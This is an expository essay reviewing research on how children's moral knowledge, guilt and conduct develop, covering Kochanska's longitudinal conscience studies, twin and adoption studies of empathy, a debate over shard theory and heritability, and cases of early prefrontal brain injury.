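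But nobody asked these students whether selling the bicycle was wrong. Some of the ninth-graders may have thought that the first buyer had only himself to blame, in which case they weren't ignoring a moral judgement. When researchers asked 331 Swiss 14-year-olds about someone who is given too much change and keeps it, 10.9% said that it was wrong and that the person would feel good. Nunner-Winkler and Sodian conclude that up to a tenth of adults give this combination of answers. Studies that used minor temptations, or participants who may not have accepted the rule, found much higher figures, of up to half.

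The form of the question also makes a large difference. When Gutzwiller-Helfenfinger and Latzko gave 285 trainee teachers the option of mixed feelings, only 2.2% consistently said that a wrongdoer would feel only good. Depending on the story, between 27% and 49% judged the act wrong and chose mixed feelings. Motivational internalists would expect this, since they claim only that someone who judges an act wrong will feel some reluctance to do it. The few who expected the wrongdoer to feel only happy are not necessarily exceptions, because a person can feel reluctant before he acts and perfectly happy a week later.

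The same adult often gives different answers to different stories. In one of the studies that Nunner-Winkler and Sodian review, 271 business and economics students responded to several temptations at work, and the correlations between their answers ranged from 0.17 to 0.35. Someone may feel bound to return a friend's money but not mind padding an expense claim. It is therefore misleading to treat moral motivation as something a child either has or lacks, or acquires for every rule at once.

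Adults are also poor at predicting their own feelings about wrongdoing. Gutzwiller-Helfenfinger and Latzko cite experiments by Nicole Ruedy and colleagues, published in 2013, in which people expected to feel guilty and generally worse after behaving unethically, but those who cheated felt better than those who hadn't. Because adults can be this wrong about themselves, a five-year-old's prediction of how a boy in a story would feel can't be strong evidence of what she cares about. Researchers therefore have to watch children who think they really have broken a rule.

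## Studies that follow children's conscience over years

A woman hands a two-year-old girl a toy, tells her how special it is and gets her to promise to be careful. It falls apart in the girl's hands. The woman says mildly that it's a pity and waits a minute, while a camera records whether the girl looks away, tenses up, says sorry or blames herself. The woman asks her what happened, leaves the room for half a minute, and comes back with the toy intact to reassure her.

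Kochanska and her colleagues at the University of Iowa study guilt by staging mishaps in which a child breaks a toy that an experimenter has rigged beforehand. Guilt is otherwise hard to observe because it is rare in everyday life and, unlike anger or fear, has no clear expression of its own. Kochanska and Aksan (2006), in *Children's Conscience and Self-Regulation*, draw together three of the group's studies, each of which followed about 100 families, starting when the children were infants or toddlers. Because the researchers saw the same children many times, they could check whether a child who feels bad about breaking things also keeps rules when nobody is watching.

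### What the Iowa researchers measure

The researchers combine the signs of discomfort after a mishap into a single guilt score. Children who score high in one mishap tend to score high in others, and the differences between toddlers persist into the preschool years. But the girl's mishap was an accident, so her discomfort doesn't show that she thinks she did wrong. She may just be worried about how the woman will react. Kochanska and Aksan don't try to separate guilt from shame at this age, because young children tend to show a mixture of unpleasant emotions after a mishap.

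To measure conduct, the researchers leave the child alone with a temptation or a chore. *The Development of Self-Regulation in the First Four Years of Life* (Kochanska, Coy and Murray, 2001) describes both. In the temptation test, a mother told her child not to touch a shelf of attractive toys and enforced the rule throughout the visit. At the end, she asked the child to do some dull sorting and went next door. After a minute, an unfamiliar woman came in, played with three of the forbidden toys and left. The child then had another six minutes alone with the toys. For the chore, the mother asked the child to finish picking up toys from the floor and left for five minutes. In other tests, the child plays for a prize in a game that is almost impossible to win without cheating.

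These are demanding tests of whether a child follows rules without supervision. But most of the rules aren't moral in Turiel's sense, since touching the shelf would be fine if the mother allowed it. A child who leaves the toys alone may think disobeying is wrong, but she may also want to please her mother or be afraid of her.

To measure moral cognition, the researchers tell children stories in which self-interest conflicts with someone else's welfare, then score how moral the children's solutions are. At about five, children also take part in a puppet interview about themselves, which covers things like whether they own up after breaking something. Kochanska's group calls this view of themselves the children's "moral self."

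### Willing and reluctant compliance

Kochanska distinguishes two ways that toddlers comply while their mother is in the room, before they reliably keep rules on their own. A child showing committed compliance picks up his toys eagerly, moves on to the next pile unprompted and claps when he has finished. Situational compliance lasts only as long as the adult keeps up the pressure. The child picks up a block when his mother tells him to, then starts playing with it and needs telling again. When the toys on a shelf are forbidden, a child shows committed compliance if she looks at them and turns away by herself, and situational compliance if she stops touching them when her mother objects but is soon back at the shelf.

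Kochanska and colleagues observed 108 children with their mothers at 14 months, and nearly all of them again at 22, 33 and 45 months. The children showed committed compliance in 40% of the half-minute intervals in which they paid attention to the shelf at 14 months, and in 85% at 45 months. They found clearing up much harder, and the corresponding figures were only 14% and 29%.

The table gives the correlations between each kind of compliance with the mother and what the children did alone at 45 months.

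| Age when observed with mother | Committed compliance and clearing up alone | Committed compliance and leaving the toys alone | Situational compliance and clearing up alone | Situational compliance and leaving the toys alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 months | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.03 | -0.24 |
| 22 months | 0.17 | 0.24 | -0.04 | -0.12 |
| 33 months | 0.32 | 0.18 | 0.03 | -0.08 |
| 45 months | 0.43 | 0.27 | -0.04 | -0.06 |

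Only committed compliance was linked to children following the rules when they were alone. Situational compliance was unrelated to clearing up, and its one statistically significant correlation in the table is negative, since the 14-month-olds who needed their mothers to keep them off the shelf were slightly worse at leaving the toys alone two and a half years later. Committed compliance was still linked to following the rules after the researchers accounted for how forcefully the mothers controlled their children. *A Longitudinal Study of the Roots of Preschoolers' Conscience* (Kochanska, Aksan and Koenig, 1995) had already reported a similar result for 99 children, whose committed compliance as toddlers, but not their situational compliance, predicted how well they followed rules at preschool age.

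So a parent who gets her son to tidy up by standing over him may not be teaching him to do it on his own. But the results are weaker evidence about motives than they seem. The coders counted compliance as "committed" partly because the child needed no reminders, and a child who needs no reminders will naturally do better when her mother isn't there to give them.

Committed compliance is also hard to treat as a general willingness to adopt the mother's aims. If it were, children who willingly left the shelf alone should also have been eager to clear up, but the two were almost entirely unrelated. Each mainly predicted its own kind of rule-following. Fearful children were better at leaving the shelf alone (a correlation of 0.38 at 22 months) but no better at clearing up, so some of what looks like commitment to a prohibition is probably caution. But Kochanska and Aksan report that toddlers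 who eagerly imitated their mothers in teaching games also showed more committed compliance, so there may be some general willingness, though less than the term "committed compliance" implies.

### What a good relationship contributes

Kochanska traces this willingness to a mutually responsive orientation between parent and child, in which they cooperate, respond readily to each other and enjoy each other's company. Researchers score it from ordinary activities such as playing or sharing a snack. The idea is that a child whose mother takes notice of what she wants comes to trust her mother, and is more willing to take notice of what her mother wants in return.

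Kochanska, Forman and colleagues (2005), in *Pathways to conscience*, tested how a child's early relationship with her mother might affect her later conscience. They scored the relationship at 9, 14 and 22 months, guilt at 45 months, and conduct and moral cognition at 56 months. At 33 months, they measured three things that might explain a connection: how much the child enjoyed being with her mother, how much committed compliance she showed, and how much force her mother used.

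The better the early relationship, the more guilt children showed later, and none of the three measures (enjoyment, committed compliance and the mother's use of force) explained this link. The relationship also predicted conduct through enjoyment and committed compliance, and moral cognition through enjoyment alone. The mother's use of force explained nothing further once the other two measures were in the model. But according to Kochanska and Aksan, children whose mothers used more force showed less discomfort after later mishaps, even after accounting for how fearful the children were and how much guilt they had shown before. They suggest that children who resent their mother's anger may blame something other than themselves for what they did.

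*Pathways to conscience* offers some support for the shared-experience account, since one relationship predicted what children felt, did and understood. But a relationship consists of thousands of episodes, and different episodes could teach different things. A girl may come to care about her mother's wishes over cheerful meals and learn why hitting is wrong when her brother cries, and a good relationship could help with both. The different routes fit this explanation at least as well as the idea that the same episodes teach everything. The analysis also assumes that nothing else produces both the enjoyment and the later conscience. An easygoing temperament, for example, could lead a child to enjoy her mother's company, obey willingly and do well on story tasks with a friendly experimenter.

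### Fearful and fearless children

To find out how fearful a toddler is, Kochanska's group takes her into a room full of odd objects. A stranger encourages her to do mildly alarming things, like putting her hand into a black box covered with fake spider webs or falling backwards onto a trampoline. Some children do these things at once, and others never do.

Kochanska's *Multiple Pathways to Conscience for Children With Different Temperaments* (1997) assessed 103 children at two to three years old, 99 of them again at four, and 90 at five. Among fearful toddlers, those whose mothers used gentle discipline had a stronger conscience at four. Among fearless toddlers, a secure attachment (roughly, a child's confidence that her mother will be there when needed) and a responsive mother predicted a stronger conscience at both four and five.

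Kochanska attributes the difference to how anxious a correction makes a child. A quiet "look, he's crying" is enough to make a fearful girl uneasy, so she listens, and the thought of repeating what she did makes her uneasy too. A fearless boy hardly notices. His mother could raise her voice until he did, but by then he would be too angry to take in the lesson. He is more likely to accept her rules if he likes doing things with her.

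Kochanska and Aksan say that the pattern held in further analyses, including one that used electrical changes in the skin to identify children who react strongly to emotional events. Still, the samples are small for a claim about two kinds of children. If half of the 90 five-year-olds had been fearless toddlers, each group had only about 45 children. Kochanska also reports the benefit of gentle discipline for fearful children only at age four. In another analysis, gentle, responsive parenting had less effect on conscience at four and a half among children who had been insecurely attached at 14 months, though attachment itself did not directly predict conscience.

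If the two routes are real, no single kind of experience is necessary to develop a conscience. A theory that children learn right from wrong through gentle correction could be true of some children but not of others who behave just as well.

The routes may also differ in whether a child gains knowledge and motivation at the same time. A fearful girl who feels uneasy while hearing why she shouldn't have pushed someone can gain both the reason and the reluctance from that one episode. A fearless boy may learn the reason from a correction that doesn't upset him, and become willing to act on it through years of warm interaction with his mother. The shared-experience account would then fit only the girl. Kochanska's results don't establish this, because they don't show what children learned from which episodes. They also don't show that fearful and fearless children have the same motive. The girl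 may want to avoid feeling bad, while the boy may want to stay on good terms with his mother, and neither motive requires a judgement that pushing is wrong.

### Whether guilt, conduct and cognition go together

Aksan and Kochanska (2005) observed children in their third and fourth years to test how closely moral emotion and moral conduct are related. They measured emotion by the child's distress after damaging something or hurting someone, and conduct by how well the child kept to a chore, a prohibition and the rules of a game without supervision. The best-fitting statistical model treated emotion and conduct as two moderately correlated factors, and this structure was almost the same at both ages.

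Children who felt worse after a mishap tended to keep rules better, though many will have been high on one and low on the other. The two factors accounted for less than half of the variation in each measure. How a child behaved during the chore depended more on things specific to the chore, or on chance, than on any general tendency to follow rules. Early conscience could be called "loosely connected" as fairly as the coherent system Kochanska and Aksan call it. It is moderately stable, with correlations between children's scores on the same component at different ages typically ranging from the 0.30s to the 0.60s, and higher from the third year onwards than before.

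Aspects of conscience also fall into two clusters in mothers' descriptions of their children. Kochanska's group developed a questionnaire for *Maternal Reports of Conscience Development and Temperament in Young Children* (1994) and used it to study 171 children aged 21 to 70 months. One cluster included guilt, apologising and empathy, and the other included confessing, making amends, following rules unsupervised and minding when other people broke them. Apologising and confessing are both actions but fell into different clusters, so the division isn't simply between feeling and doing. The biggest changes in most aspects of conscience came at around age three.

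Kochanska and Aksan report that children already differ reliably in both distress and conduct before their second birthday, and they think moral cognition emerges later. Nunner-Winkler's two-step theory puts knowledge first. They disagree partly about what counts as evidence of each. Kochanska's group treats a toddler's tension after breaking a toy as moral emotion, but to show moral cognition a child has to work out solutions to stories, which takes a good deal of language. Nunner-Winkler accepts a simple statement of the rule as knowledge, but infers motivation from what a child says about a thief's feelings. Each side used the easier test for whatever it concluded came first, so neither order is good evidence about whether moral knowledge and motivation develop together.

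*Children's conscience during toddler and preschool years* (Kochanska, Koenig and colleagues, 2010) followed 100 children for longer and measured rule-following and empathy separately. At 25, 38 and 52 months, the researchers observed how well each child followed each parent's rules when alone, and how much concern the child showed when each parent pretended to be in distress. They gave the puppet interview at 67 months. At 80 months, parents and teachers rated how prosocial, rule-abiding and antisocial the children were.

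Children who had followed their parents' rules better got better ratings. For the mother's rules, the moral self explained this link, since children who had kept them were more likely to see themselves as good, and children who saw themselves as good got better ratings. Concern for the mother also predicted better ratings, but not through the moral self. Caring about a parent's distress and keeping a parent's rules thus seem to contribute to good behaviour in at least partly different ways. The role of the moral self needs more testing, because in one of the group's earlier samples it explained later conduct only in boys, to the researchers' surprise.

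### When judgement and conduct come apart

Hawley and Geldhof (2012), in *Preschoolers' Social Dominance, Moral Cognition, and Moral Behavior*, expected the parts of morality to be only loosely related. They see moral norms as tools of a group's most powerful members, so a dominant child has good reason to know the rules whether or not she means to keep them. As expected, among the 153 preschoolers they assessed, knowing the rules did not reliably go with having an internalised conscience. Hawley and Geldhof took this to show that such knowledge has no bearing on how children behave.

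By preschool, nearly every child thinks it's wrong to hurt an innocent person on purpose. Because this knowledge varies so little between children, it can't predict much, but it could still be necessary for developing a conscience. Similarly, nearly all drivers know what a red light means, so testing them on it wouldn't predict who has accidents, even though nobody could drive safely without knowing it.

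A later preregistered study outside Iowa, *The Homogeneity and Heterogeneity of Moral Functioning in Preschool* (Tan, Mikami and colleagues, 2021), used more varied measures with 171 children aged three to six. The researchers included Hamlin, who had argued that infants have an innate moral core. The children had chances to help an experimenter, comfort her when she banged her knee, share stickers, and divide stickers between two dolls. They also judged a child who pushed another off a swing, a child who threw away a paper bag without knowing it held a cupcake, and puppets that tried and failed to help or hinder.

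Children who helped more also comforted more (a correlation of 0.21), and those who comforted more shared slightly more (0.15). Children who judged the swing-pusher more harshly also tended to be harsher on the child who threw away the cupcake by accident (0.20). Tan and colleagues had predicted that judgements and actions would be unrelated, and only one of the twelve correlations between them was statistically significant. The more helpful children judged the child who threw away the cupcake slightly more harshly (0.15), which doesn't suggest moral insight, since it was an accident.

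These results don't clearly point to two separate systems, because the correlations among the actions were also tiny. Each judgement score came from only one or two questions. The average rating for pushing a child off a swing was 2.61, on a scale where 2 meant "a little good" and 3 meant "a little bad", so many of the children may not have understood the scale. Poor measures can make related abilities look unrelated. The sample was large enough to detect a correlation of 0.3 almost every time, so there is probably no moderate link between these particular scores. A better test of judgement might still reveal one.

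The choice of test may also explain why Kochanska's group does find that moral cognition goes with the rest of conscience. In their stories, a child has to choose between self-interest and someone else's welfare. Her answer depends partly on what she cares about, so the task measures some motivation along with knowledge. Tan and colleagues asked whether an act was all right, which is closer to testing moral knowledge alone. If so, the two sets of results don't conflict. How much weight a preschooler gives to other people in a story may be related to how she behaves, even though her judgment of whether an act is all right isn't.

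Self-control could also make the parts of conscience look more connected than they are. In *Inhibitory Control as a Contributor to Conscience in Childhood*, Kochanska, Murray and Coy (1997) followed 83 children from toddlerhood to early school age. Those who were better at suppressing an impulse did better on moral conduct, moral cognition and moral self. Tan and colleagues also found that inhibitory control and empathic concern were important predictors of moral functioning. A child who can hold back will find it easier to leave a toy alone and to think before she answers a question about a story. Conduct and cognition would then be correlated across children even if they didn't need either one to learn the other.

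### Longer follow-ups and the limits of the design

In *Developmental trajectory from early responses to transgressions to future antisocial behavior*, Kim, Kochanska and colleagues (2013) followed 102 families until the children were eight and also studied a second sample. They found evidence that the link between a child's early reactions to her transgressions and her later antisocial behaviour depends on her relationship with her parents. This fits the findings on fearless children, since it suggests that a child who isn't much bothered by breaking a toy won't necessarily become antisocial.

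There is less evidence about what happens after that. According to *Associations between Parenting, Temperament-Related Self-Regulation and the Moral Self in Middle Childhood*, published in 2023, few researchers have studied the moral self in middle childhood. A toddler's own reaction to a mishap might predict adult conduct better than the early interview answers in LOGIC did, because her reaction doesn't depend on how well she understands other people.

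Nearly all the evidence on committed compliance and mutual responsiveness comes from one laboratory. Several of the papers draw on the same three samples, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if independent teams had studied different children. The parents were volunteers, and in the study of 108 children, every child's parents lived together and 97% of the mothers were white. Firm control might not have the same effect on conscience in communities where parents expect instant obedience, or where a toddler who wanders off is in danger.

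The studies also can't establish that a good relationship produces a conscience, because a cooperative baby makes it easier for her mother to be responsive. An experiment could test this, and a grant description on Grantome outlines one with 190 children of low-income mothers, half of whom would take part in a ten-week intervention. If the intervention improved the relationship and the children's consciences then grew stronger, it would be hard to attribute the change to the children's temperaments, or to the genes they share with their mothers, which could partly explain the other results in this literature.

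## Twin and adoption studies

In ordinary families, it is hard to separate what children learn from their parents from what they inherit, because parents both raise their children and supply their genes, as the psychologist Luke Hyde points out in Penn State's account of his research. Twin studies address this problem by comparing identical twins with fraternal twins, who share fewer of their genes. Adoption studies compare children with the birth parents who supplied their genes and the adoptive parents who raised them.

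### How a twin study divides up the differences

Identical twins share all their genes, and fraternal twins share on average half of the genes that vary between people. Researchers compare how alike identical and fraternal twins are, and use the result to divide the differences between children into genetic, shared environment and individual environment parts. The shared environment is whatever else makes children in the same home alike, such as a father who talks a lot about feelings. The individual environment is everything else that makes twins differ, such as having different friends, and it also includes measurement error.

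The correlation between identical twins reflects the full genetic part plus the shared environment. The correlation between fraternal twins reflects half the genetic part plus the shared environment, so the difference between the two correlations is half the genetic part.

In *Genetic and environmental influences on structure of the social brain in childhood*, parents rated their children's empathy, and the correlation was 0.75 for identical twins and 0.42 for fraternal twins. That gives:

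- genes: 2 × (0.75 − 0.42) = 0.66
- shared environment: 0.75 − 0.66 = 0.09
- individual environment and error: 1 − 0.75 = 0.25

The researchers' statistical model gave similar estimates of 0.59 for genes, 0.15 for the shared environment and 0.27 for the nonshared environment. The margins of error were wide, so the genetic part could be anywhere from 0.39 to 0.79, and the shared environment could account for anywhere from none to two fifths of the differences.

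The first of these figures is the heritability. It describes differences between children, so it doesn't mean that 59% of any one girl's empathy comes from her genes. The behaviour geneticist Eric Turkheimer stresses in *Missing Heritability Revisited* that a trait's heritability is specific to a particular population, time and place. The heritability of finger number is low, even though genes build hands with five fingers, because most adults with fewer have had an accident. Similarly, because nearly all preschoolers think it's wrong to hurt people, a twin study can't show whether they are born with that belief or learn it. A highly heritable trait can still be changed. For example, short sight runs in families, but glasses correct it.

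The method also assumes that identical twins' environments are no more alike than fraternal twins' environments, as Knafo and Plomin (2006) explain. If parents treat identical twins more alike, and this affects the trait, the calculation counts the effect as genetic. A mother who thinks of her identical twins as alike may also give them similar ratings. Sasha Gusev, a critic of twin studies quoted in *Highlights From The Comments On Missing Heritability*, adds that twin models count interactions between genes and the shared environment as heritability. For example, if praise helped only children with certain genes, its effect would look genetic.

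According to *The Good News Is That One Side Has Definitively Won*, studies that search for the genes themselves have typically accounted for 10–20% of the variation in traits for which twin studies attribute at least 50% to genes, and researchers disagree about why. It's therefore safer to trust the broad pattern in twin results than any exact percentage.

### Empathy in toddler twins

Knafo and colleagues observed 409 pairs of twins in Colorado, 230 of them identical, at 14, 20, 24 and 36 months. At each age, the mother and an examiner each pretended to hurt themselves in front of each twin while the other was out of the room, once at home and once in the laboratory. Different observers scored the two twins so that one child's reaction couldn't influence the other's score. They rated concern and what the researchers call hypothesis testing, which is much the same as inquiry in the Israeli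 study of infants.

Children who showed more concern also tended to inquire more, and those who responded more to their mothers tended to respond more to the examiner. The researchers treated what the four measures (concern and inquiry, each towards mother and examiner) had in common as a general disposition towards empathy, and estimated how much genes and environment contributed to differences in it.

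| Age | Genes | Shared environment | Individual environment and error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 months | 0.00 | 0.69 | 0.31 |
| 20 months | 0.00 | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| 24 months | 0.34 | 0.30 | 0.36 |
| 36 months | 0.47 | 0.00 | 0.53 |

The influence of genes seems to grow as the influence of the shared home declines. The change is smaller than the table suggests, though, because the table's figures leave out variation specific to any one measure. When the researchers averaged the four scores instead, genes accounted for 25% of the variation at 36 months.

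Estimates for individual measures are even less reliable. For inquiry towards the examiner at 36 months, the correlations were 0.50 for identical twins and 0.30 for fraternal twins. Doubling the difference gives an estimate of 0.40 for genes and leaves 0.10 for the shared environment. The fitted model gives almost the reverse, about 0.04 for genes and 0.38 for the shared environment. Knafo and colleagues had simplified the model by dropping influences that weren't statistically significant, and 341 pairs are too few to separate the effects of genes and shared environment reliably for a single behaviour.

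The early results fit the shared-experience account, because at 14 months something about the home seems to raise or lower concern and inquiry together. But that influence could consist of thousands of different episodes. Some of the effect may even come from the mother's acting, since both twins watched her and would react more to a convincing performance.

Toddlers who showed more empathy were also more likely to help or comfort the victim, with correlations of 0.12 to 0.29. Genes explained about half of this link at 24 months and none of it at the other ages. Most of the link came from the individual environment, so the twin who showed more empathy tended to be the one who helped. Each child's own experiences could teach both, or one twin could have been tired that day, which would lower both scores because the observers rated empathy and helping from the same scenes.

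### Feeling and understanding have partly different sources

The two kinds of empathy look less alike when older participants are included. In *The genetic and environmental origins of emotional and cognitive empathy*, Abramson, Uzefovsky and colleagues (2020) combined earlier twin studies and estimated the heritability of affective empathy at 48.3% (with a margin from 41.3% to 50.6%) and that of cognitive empathy at 26.9% (18.1% to 35.8%). When researchers measured cognitive empathy with performance tests, the shared environment accounted for 11.9% of the differences. Growing up in the same home therefore seems to make children slightly more alike in how well they understand emotions.

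Schapira, Elfenbein and colleagues (2019), in *Shared Environment Effects on Children's Emotion Recognition*, tested how well 344 seven-year-old twins identified emotions from faces and voices. Identical twins were no more alike than fraternal twins, which suggests that genes made no difference, but only 59 of the pairs were identical. By contrast, *Dopamine D4 receptor polymorphism and sex interact to predict children's affective knowledge* cites a study of ten-year-olds that found substantial heritability for recognising facial expressions.

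Children can learn to feel and to understand from the same experiences even if differences between children in feeling and in understanding have different causes. Suppose two boys push a playmate and he cries. Both learn that pushing hurts and become reluctant to do it, but one becomes more reluctant because he inherited a stronger reaction to crying. The other boy understands better why the playmate was upset because his mother explains it to him at home. The differences in feeling between the boys are then mostly genetic and the differences in understanding mostly come from home, although both boys learned both things from the same episode.

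Abramson's results count against the claim that whatever makes one child learn more than another from an experience affects feeling and understanding equally. They can't show whether children need one to acquire the other. The kind of understanding studied was also cognitive empathy, which is not the same as moral knowledge.

### A mother's antisocial behaviour and a child she didn't raise

Twin studies give higher figures for callous-unemotional traits, meaning low guilt, low empathy and shallow emotion in a child or adolescent. *Conduct disorders and psychopathy in children and adolescents* reports heritabilities between 42% and 68%. *Genetic and environmental influences on the developmental trajectory of callous‐unemotional traits* (Takahashi, Pease and colleagues, 2020) used mothers' ratings of 8,958 twin pairs between ages 7 and 16. Genes accounted for 76.5% of the differences in children's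 initial levels of these traits, but only 43.6% of the differences in how the traits changed over time.

*Heritable and Nonheritable Pathways to Early Callous-Unemotional Behaviors* (Hyde et al., 2016) reports an adoption study of the same traits in 561 American children. Half had joined their adoptive families within two days of birth, and all within about three months. The researchers measured the biological mothers' antisocial behaviour using the ten most serious items from their self-reports. When the children were 27 months old, their adoptive mothers rated them on five items, including a lack of guilt after misbehaving.

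Hyde and colleagues found that adopted children whose biological mothers reported more severe antisocial behaviour had higher callous-unemotional scores. The effect was small, with a difference of one standard deviation in the mother's behaviour going with a difference of 0.16 standard deviations in the child's score. The mother's behaviour didn't predict defiance or attention problems. Genes are the obvious explanation, but conditions in the womb could also have contributed. The study adjusted for complications around birth, though this may not have captured everything that happened during pregnancy.

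The adoptive mother's behaviour also predicted the child's callous-unemotional score. When the children were 18 months old, the researchers filmed some of them clearing up toys for three minutes and counted how often the mother said things like "good job". Children who received more praise had lower scores nine months later (an effect of −0.19), even after the researchers accounted for their scores at 18 months.

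Praise from adoptive mothers also seemed to cancel the inherited risk. The effect of the biological mother's antisocial behaviour was 0.24 among children who received little praise and 0.01 among those who received a lot.

This result is striking but needs replicating. The researchers coded praise in only one of their two cohorts, which had 334 children, and three minutes is a short sample of parenting. A mother can thank her son for picking up a block only if he picks one up, so the praise partly measures how willing the child was. Most of the adoptive families were also well off, and few of the children had serious behaviour problems. The study measured guilt and feeling rather than moral knowledge, so it can't show whether the high-scoring children knew less about right and wrong.

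### Miller's objection to shard theory

In 2022, the evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller argued that findings like these count against shard theory, which holds that people learn their values with the help of simple reward signals that genes provide. Pope and Turner, who proposed the theory, assume that most brain circuits start out largely random and acquire their content through learning. They also argue that the genome can't directly make people afraid of death, for example, because each person learns the concept of death and stores it in a slightly different place in the brain.

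Miller calls shard theory a relatively "blank slate" view and thinks the evidence contradicts it. Political values are about 40% heritable, and religious and moral values are also heritable to some degree. He argues that if genes only set up a few rewards before birth and experience did the rest, heritability should fall as children grow up, but for many traits it rises. He puts the heritability of intelligence at about 20% in infancy and 80% in adulthood. Genes also influence the structure of the whole cortex, including the areas that shard theorists say start out random. He thinks the argument about death would also wrongly imply that genes can't build a spine, since the genome has no access to a finished spine either.

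Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher and author of *Heritability*, a guide to the subject, replied that learning and heritability are easily compatible. If people inherit different reward signals, those with similar signals will gradually develop similar lives and opinions. A girl with an inborn leaning towards authoritarian ideas won't hold them until she comes across them, but by adulthood she has probably done so and found them appealing. On this account, heritability should rise with age. Byrnes added that reward signals change as the body matures, most obviously at puberty.

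In reply, Pope guessed that genes explain about half of the variation in a typical trait, including values, and said that shard theory concerns how they do so. Turner had already made a similar argument, pointing out that mathematical ability is heritable too, although algebra is almost certainly not encoded in the genome. Genes might instead affect how quickly certain brain regions learn, or how their cells are first connected.

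Miller was not fully persuaded. He thinks calling a value "learned" discourages people from asking what it evolved to do. He also thinks the genome relies on children encountering certain things in the world, much as lungs need air to grow properly.

The replies succeed on the narrow question of heritability. Miller's own list of heritable values includes opinions on foreign policy, which nobody thinks the genome encodes. Genes must affect such opinions indirectly, for example through how threatening a person finds strangers. So a value can be heritable without the genes encoding it. The twin studies do rule out the idea that everyone starts with the same rewards and the same way of learning, and that only experience makes people differ, but Pope and Turner say they never held this view.

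*Heritable temperament pathways to early callous–unemotional behaviour* (Waller, Trentacosta and colleagues, 2016) studied the same adopted children and suggests how an indirect route might work. According to *Conduct disorders and psychopathy in children and adolescents*, it found that children of more fearless biological mothers were more fearless at 18 months, and that these children were more callous-unemotional at 27 months. Fearlessness isn't a moral value, but Kochanska found that a fearless toddler may need a different kind of upbringing to develop a conscience. Biological mothers who were less affectionate and sociable also had more callous-unemotional children, but the researchers found no matching difference in the children's sociability at 18 months, so this link remains unexplained.

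However, Pope accepts that shard theory predicts no particular level of heritability and only rules out extreme genetic determinism, so the twin results can't support the theory either. For instance, the heritability of empathy rises between 14 and 36 months. Byrnes would expect this if inherited rewards shaped learning over time, and Miller would expect it if genes built a specialised capacity for concern that matured in the second year. To choose between these explanations, researchers would need to find out whether children can come to care about something without any experience that could have taught them to.

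## Early brain injury, psychopathy and autism

An American accountant, known to researchers as EVR, was 35 when surgeons removed a tumour and some surrounding tissue from the front of his brain. He remained intelligent, but over the next few years he went bankrupt, lost several jobs and divorced twice. At 40, he discussed Kohlberg's moral dilemmas at least as well as most adults. *Unravelling moral cognition in acquired brain injury* (Lloyd, Montoya and colleagues, 2021), a review of 27 studies, places his reasoning at the late conventional or early postconventional level.

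The operation had damaged EVR's ventromedial prefrontal cortex (vmPFC), an area low in the front of the brain, near the midline, that helps people feel how good or bad a possible outcome would be. An adult who loses the vmPFC has already learned right from wrong, so researchers can test inseparability by seeing whether that knowledge survives when the motivation weakens. If the loss happened in infancy, they can see whether the person ever acquired the knowledge, which comes closer to testing dependence in learning.

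### Injury in adulthood

Adina Roskies, who criticised the weakened forms of internalism, has used patients like EVR as a counterexample to internalism itself. These patients learned moral concepts in the ordinary way and can still apply them, so it is hard to claim that they never had the concepts. Yet their judgements no longer seem to motivate them. Jeanette Kennett and Cordelia Fine reply that an opinion about Heinz is different from the judgement "I mustn't do this now", and that the patients may not make the second kind of judgement when it matters.

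But patients injured as adults don't fit the description of an amoralist very well. They are impulsive and make terrible decisions, but they seldom steal or attack anyone, and they often harm themselves more than they harm others. Going bankrupt isn't immoral, so EVR's history is better evidence of bad judgement than of missing moral motivation.

Their moral judgements aren't entirely normal either. In five studies that Lloyd and colleagues reviewed, patients with vmPFC damage were more willing than other people to endorse harming one person directly to save several, for example by pushing a stranger off a bridge. In two others, they were more lenient about failed attempts to harm someone.

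Recent experiments have tested these patients' motivation to help other people. Lockwood, Cutler and colleagues, in *Human ventromedial prefrontal cortex is necessary for prosocial motivation*, let 25 patients choose between resting and making an effort to earn rewards for themselves or another person. The patients behaved less prosocially than people with other brain injuries or none. Gueguen, Cutler and colleagues (2025), in *Ventromedial prefrontal cortex lesions disrupt learning to reward others*, asked 28 patients to learn which of two symbols usually won points. The points earned money for the patient in some rounds, money for a stranger in others, and nothing in the rest. Compared with the control groups, the patients did worse when they played for the stranger than when they played for nobody, although their self-reported empathy was no lower than other people's.

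Unlike healthy people, these patients also learned no better when the rewards went to themselves than when they went to nobody, so part of their deficit may be a weaker response to reward in general. The task may also not measure moral motivation, since nobody has a duty to win a stranger a few pounds. Still, adults with this injury seem to keep most of their moral knowledge while losing some of their motivation to benefit others. This counts somewhat against the view that knowledge and motivation must weaken together, but it doesn't refute internalism, because these patients still have some motivation.

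### Two people injured before 16 months

In 1999, Steven Anderson, Antonio Damasio and colleagues at the University of Iowa described two adults whose prefrontal cortex had been damaged when they were babies. The first, a woman of 20, had been run over by a vehicle at 15 months. The second, a man of 23, had had a tumour removed at three months. Both came from stable homes with college-educated parents, and their siblings behaved normally.

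The woman seemed to recover within days, but by age three she hardly responded to punishment. As a teenager she lied constantly, stole from her family and was arrested repeatedly for shoplifting. When she had a baby at 18, she was dangerously insensitive to its needs. The man caused only mild trouble at school. After he left, he ran up large debts, stole, threatened people and sometimes assaulted them. Neither expressed guilt. Anderson and colleagues had studied more than 25 people injured as adults, who generally weren't antisocial in this way.

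Both patients had normal intelligence. The researchers gave them several further tests:

- **Kohlberg's interview.** Both reasoned at the preconventional level, mostly about how to avoid punishment.
- **Everyday social problems.** They had to suggest what two people could do if they wanted to watch different television channels, or say what would happen after someone received too much money by mistake. They thought of few solutions and rarely considered the consequences.
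- **A gambling game.** Each card from two of the four decks paid $100, but those decks also cost the player $1,250 in penalties for every ten cards. The other two paid $50 a card and cost $250 for every ten. A player who stuck to the high-paying decks therefore lost $250 every ten cards, while one who chose the others gained $250. Healthy players came to prefer the profitable decks, but neither patient did.
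- **Sweating.** After some practice, healthy players began to sweat slightly before choosing a risky card. The patients didn't, although they reacted normally to a sudden loud noise.

Patients injured as adults also fail the gambling game and don't sweat before risky choices, but they can answer the verbal questions about moral and social problems. Anderson and colleagues concluded that the two patients injured as babies may never have acquired the social knowledge that other people learn as children. They suggested that the injury had destroyed a control on the brain's reward and punishment system, so that the two could no longer learn what people normally learn from reward and punishment. It is surprising that the deficit lasted, because children who lose the whole left half of the cortex at a similar age seem to recover more of their language than these two recovered of their social understanding.

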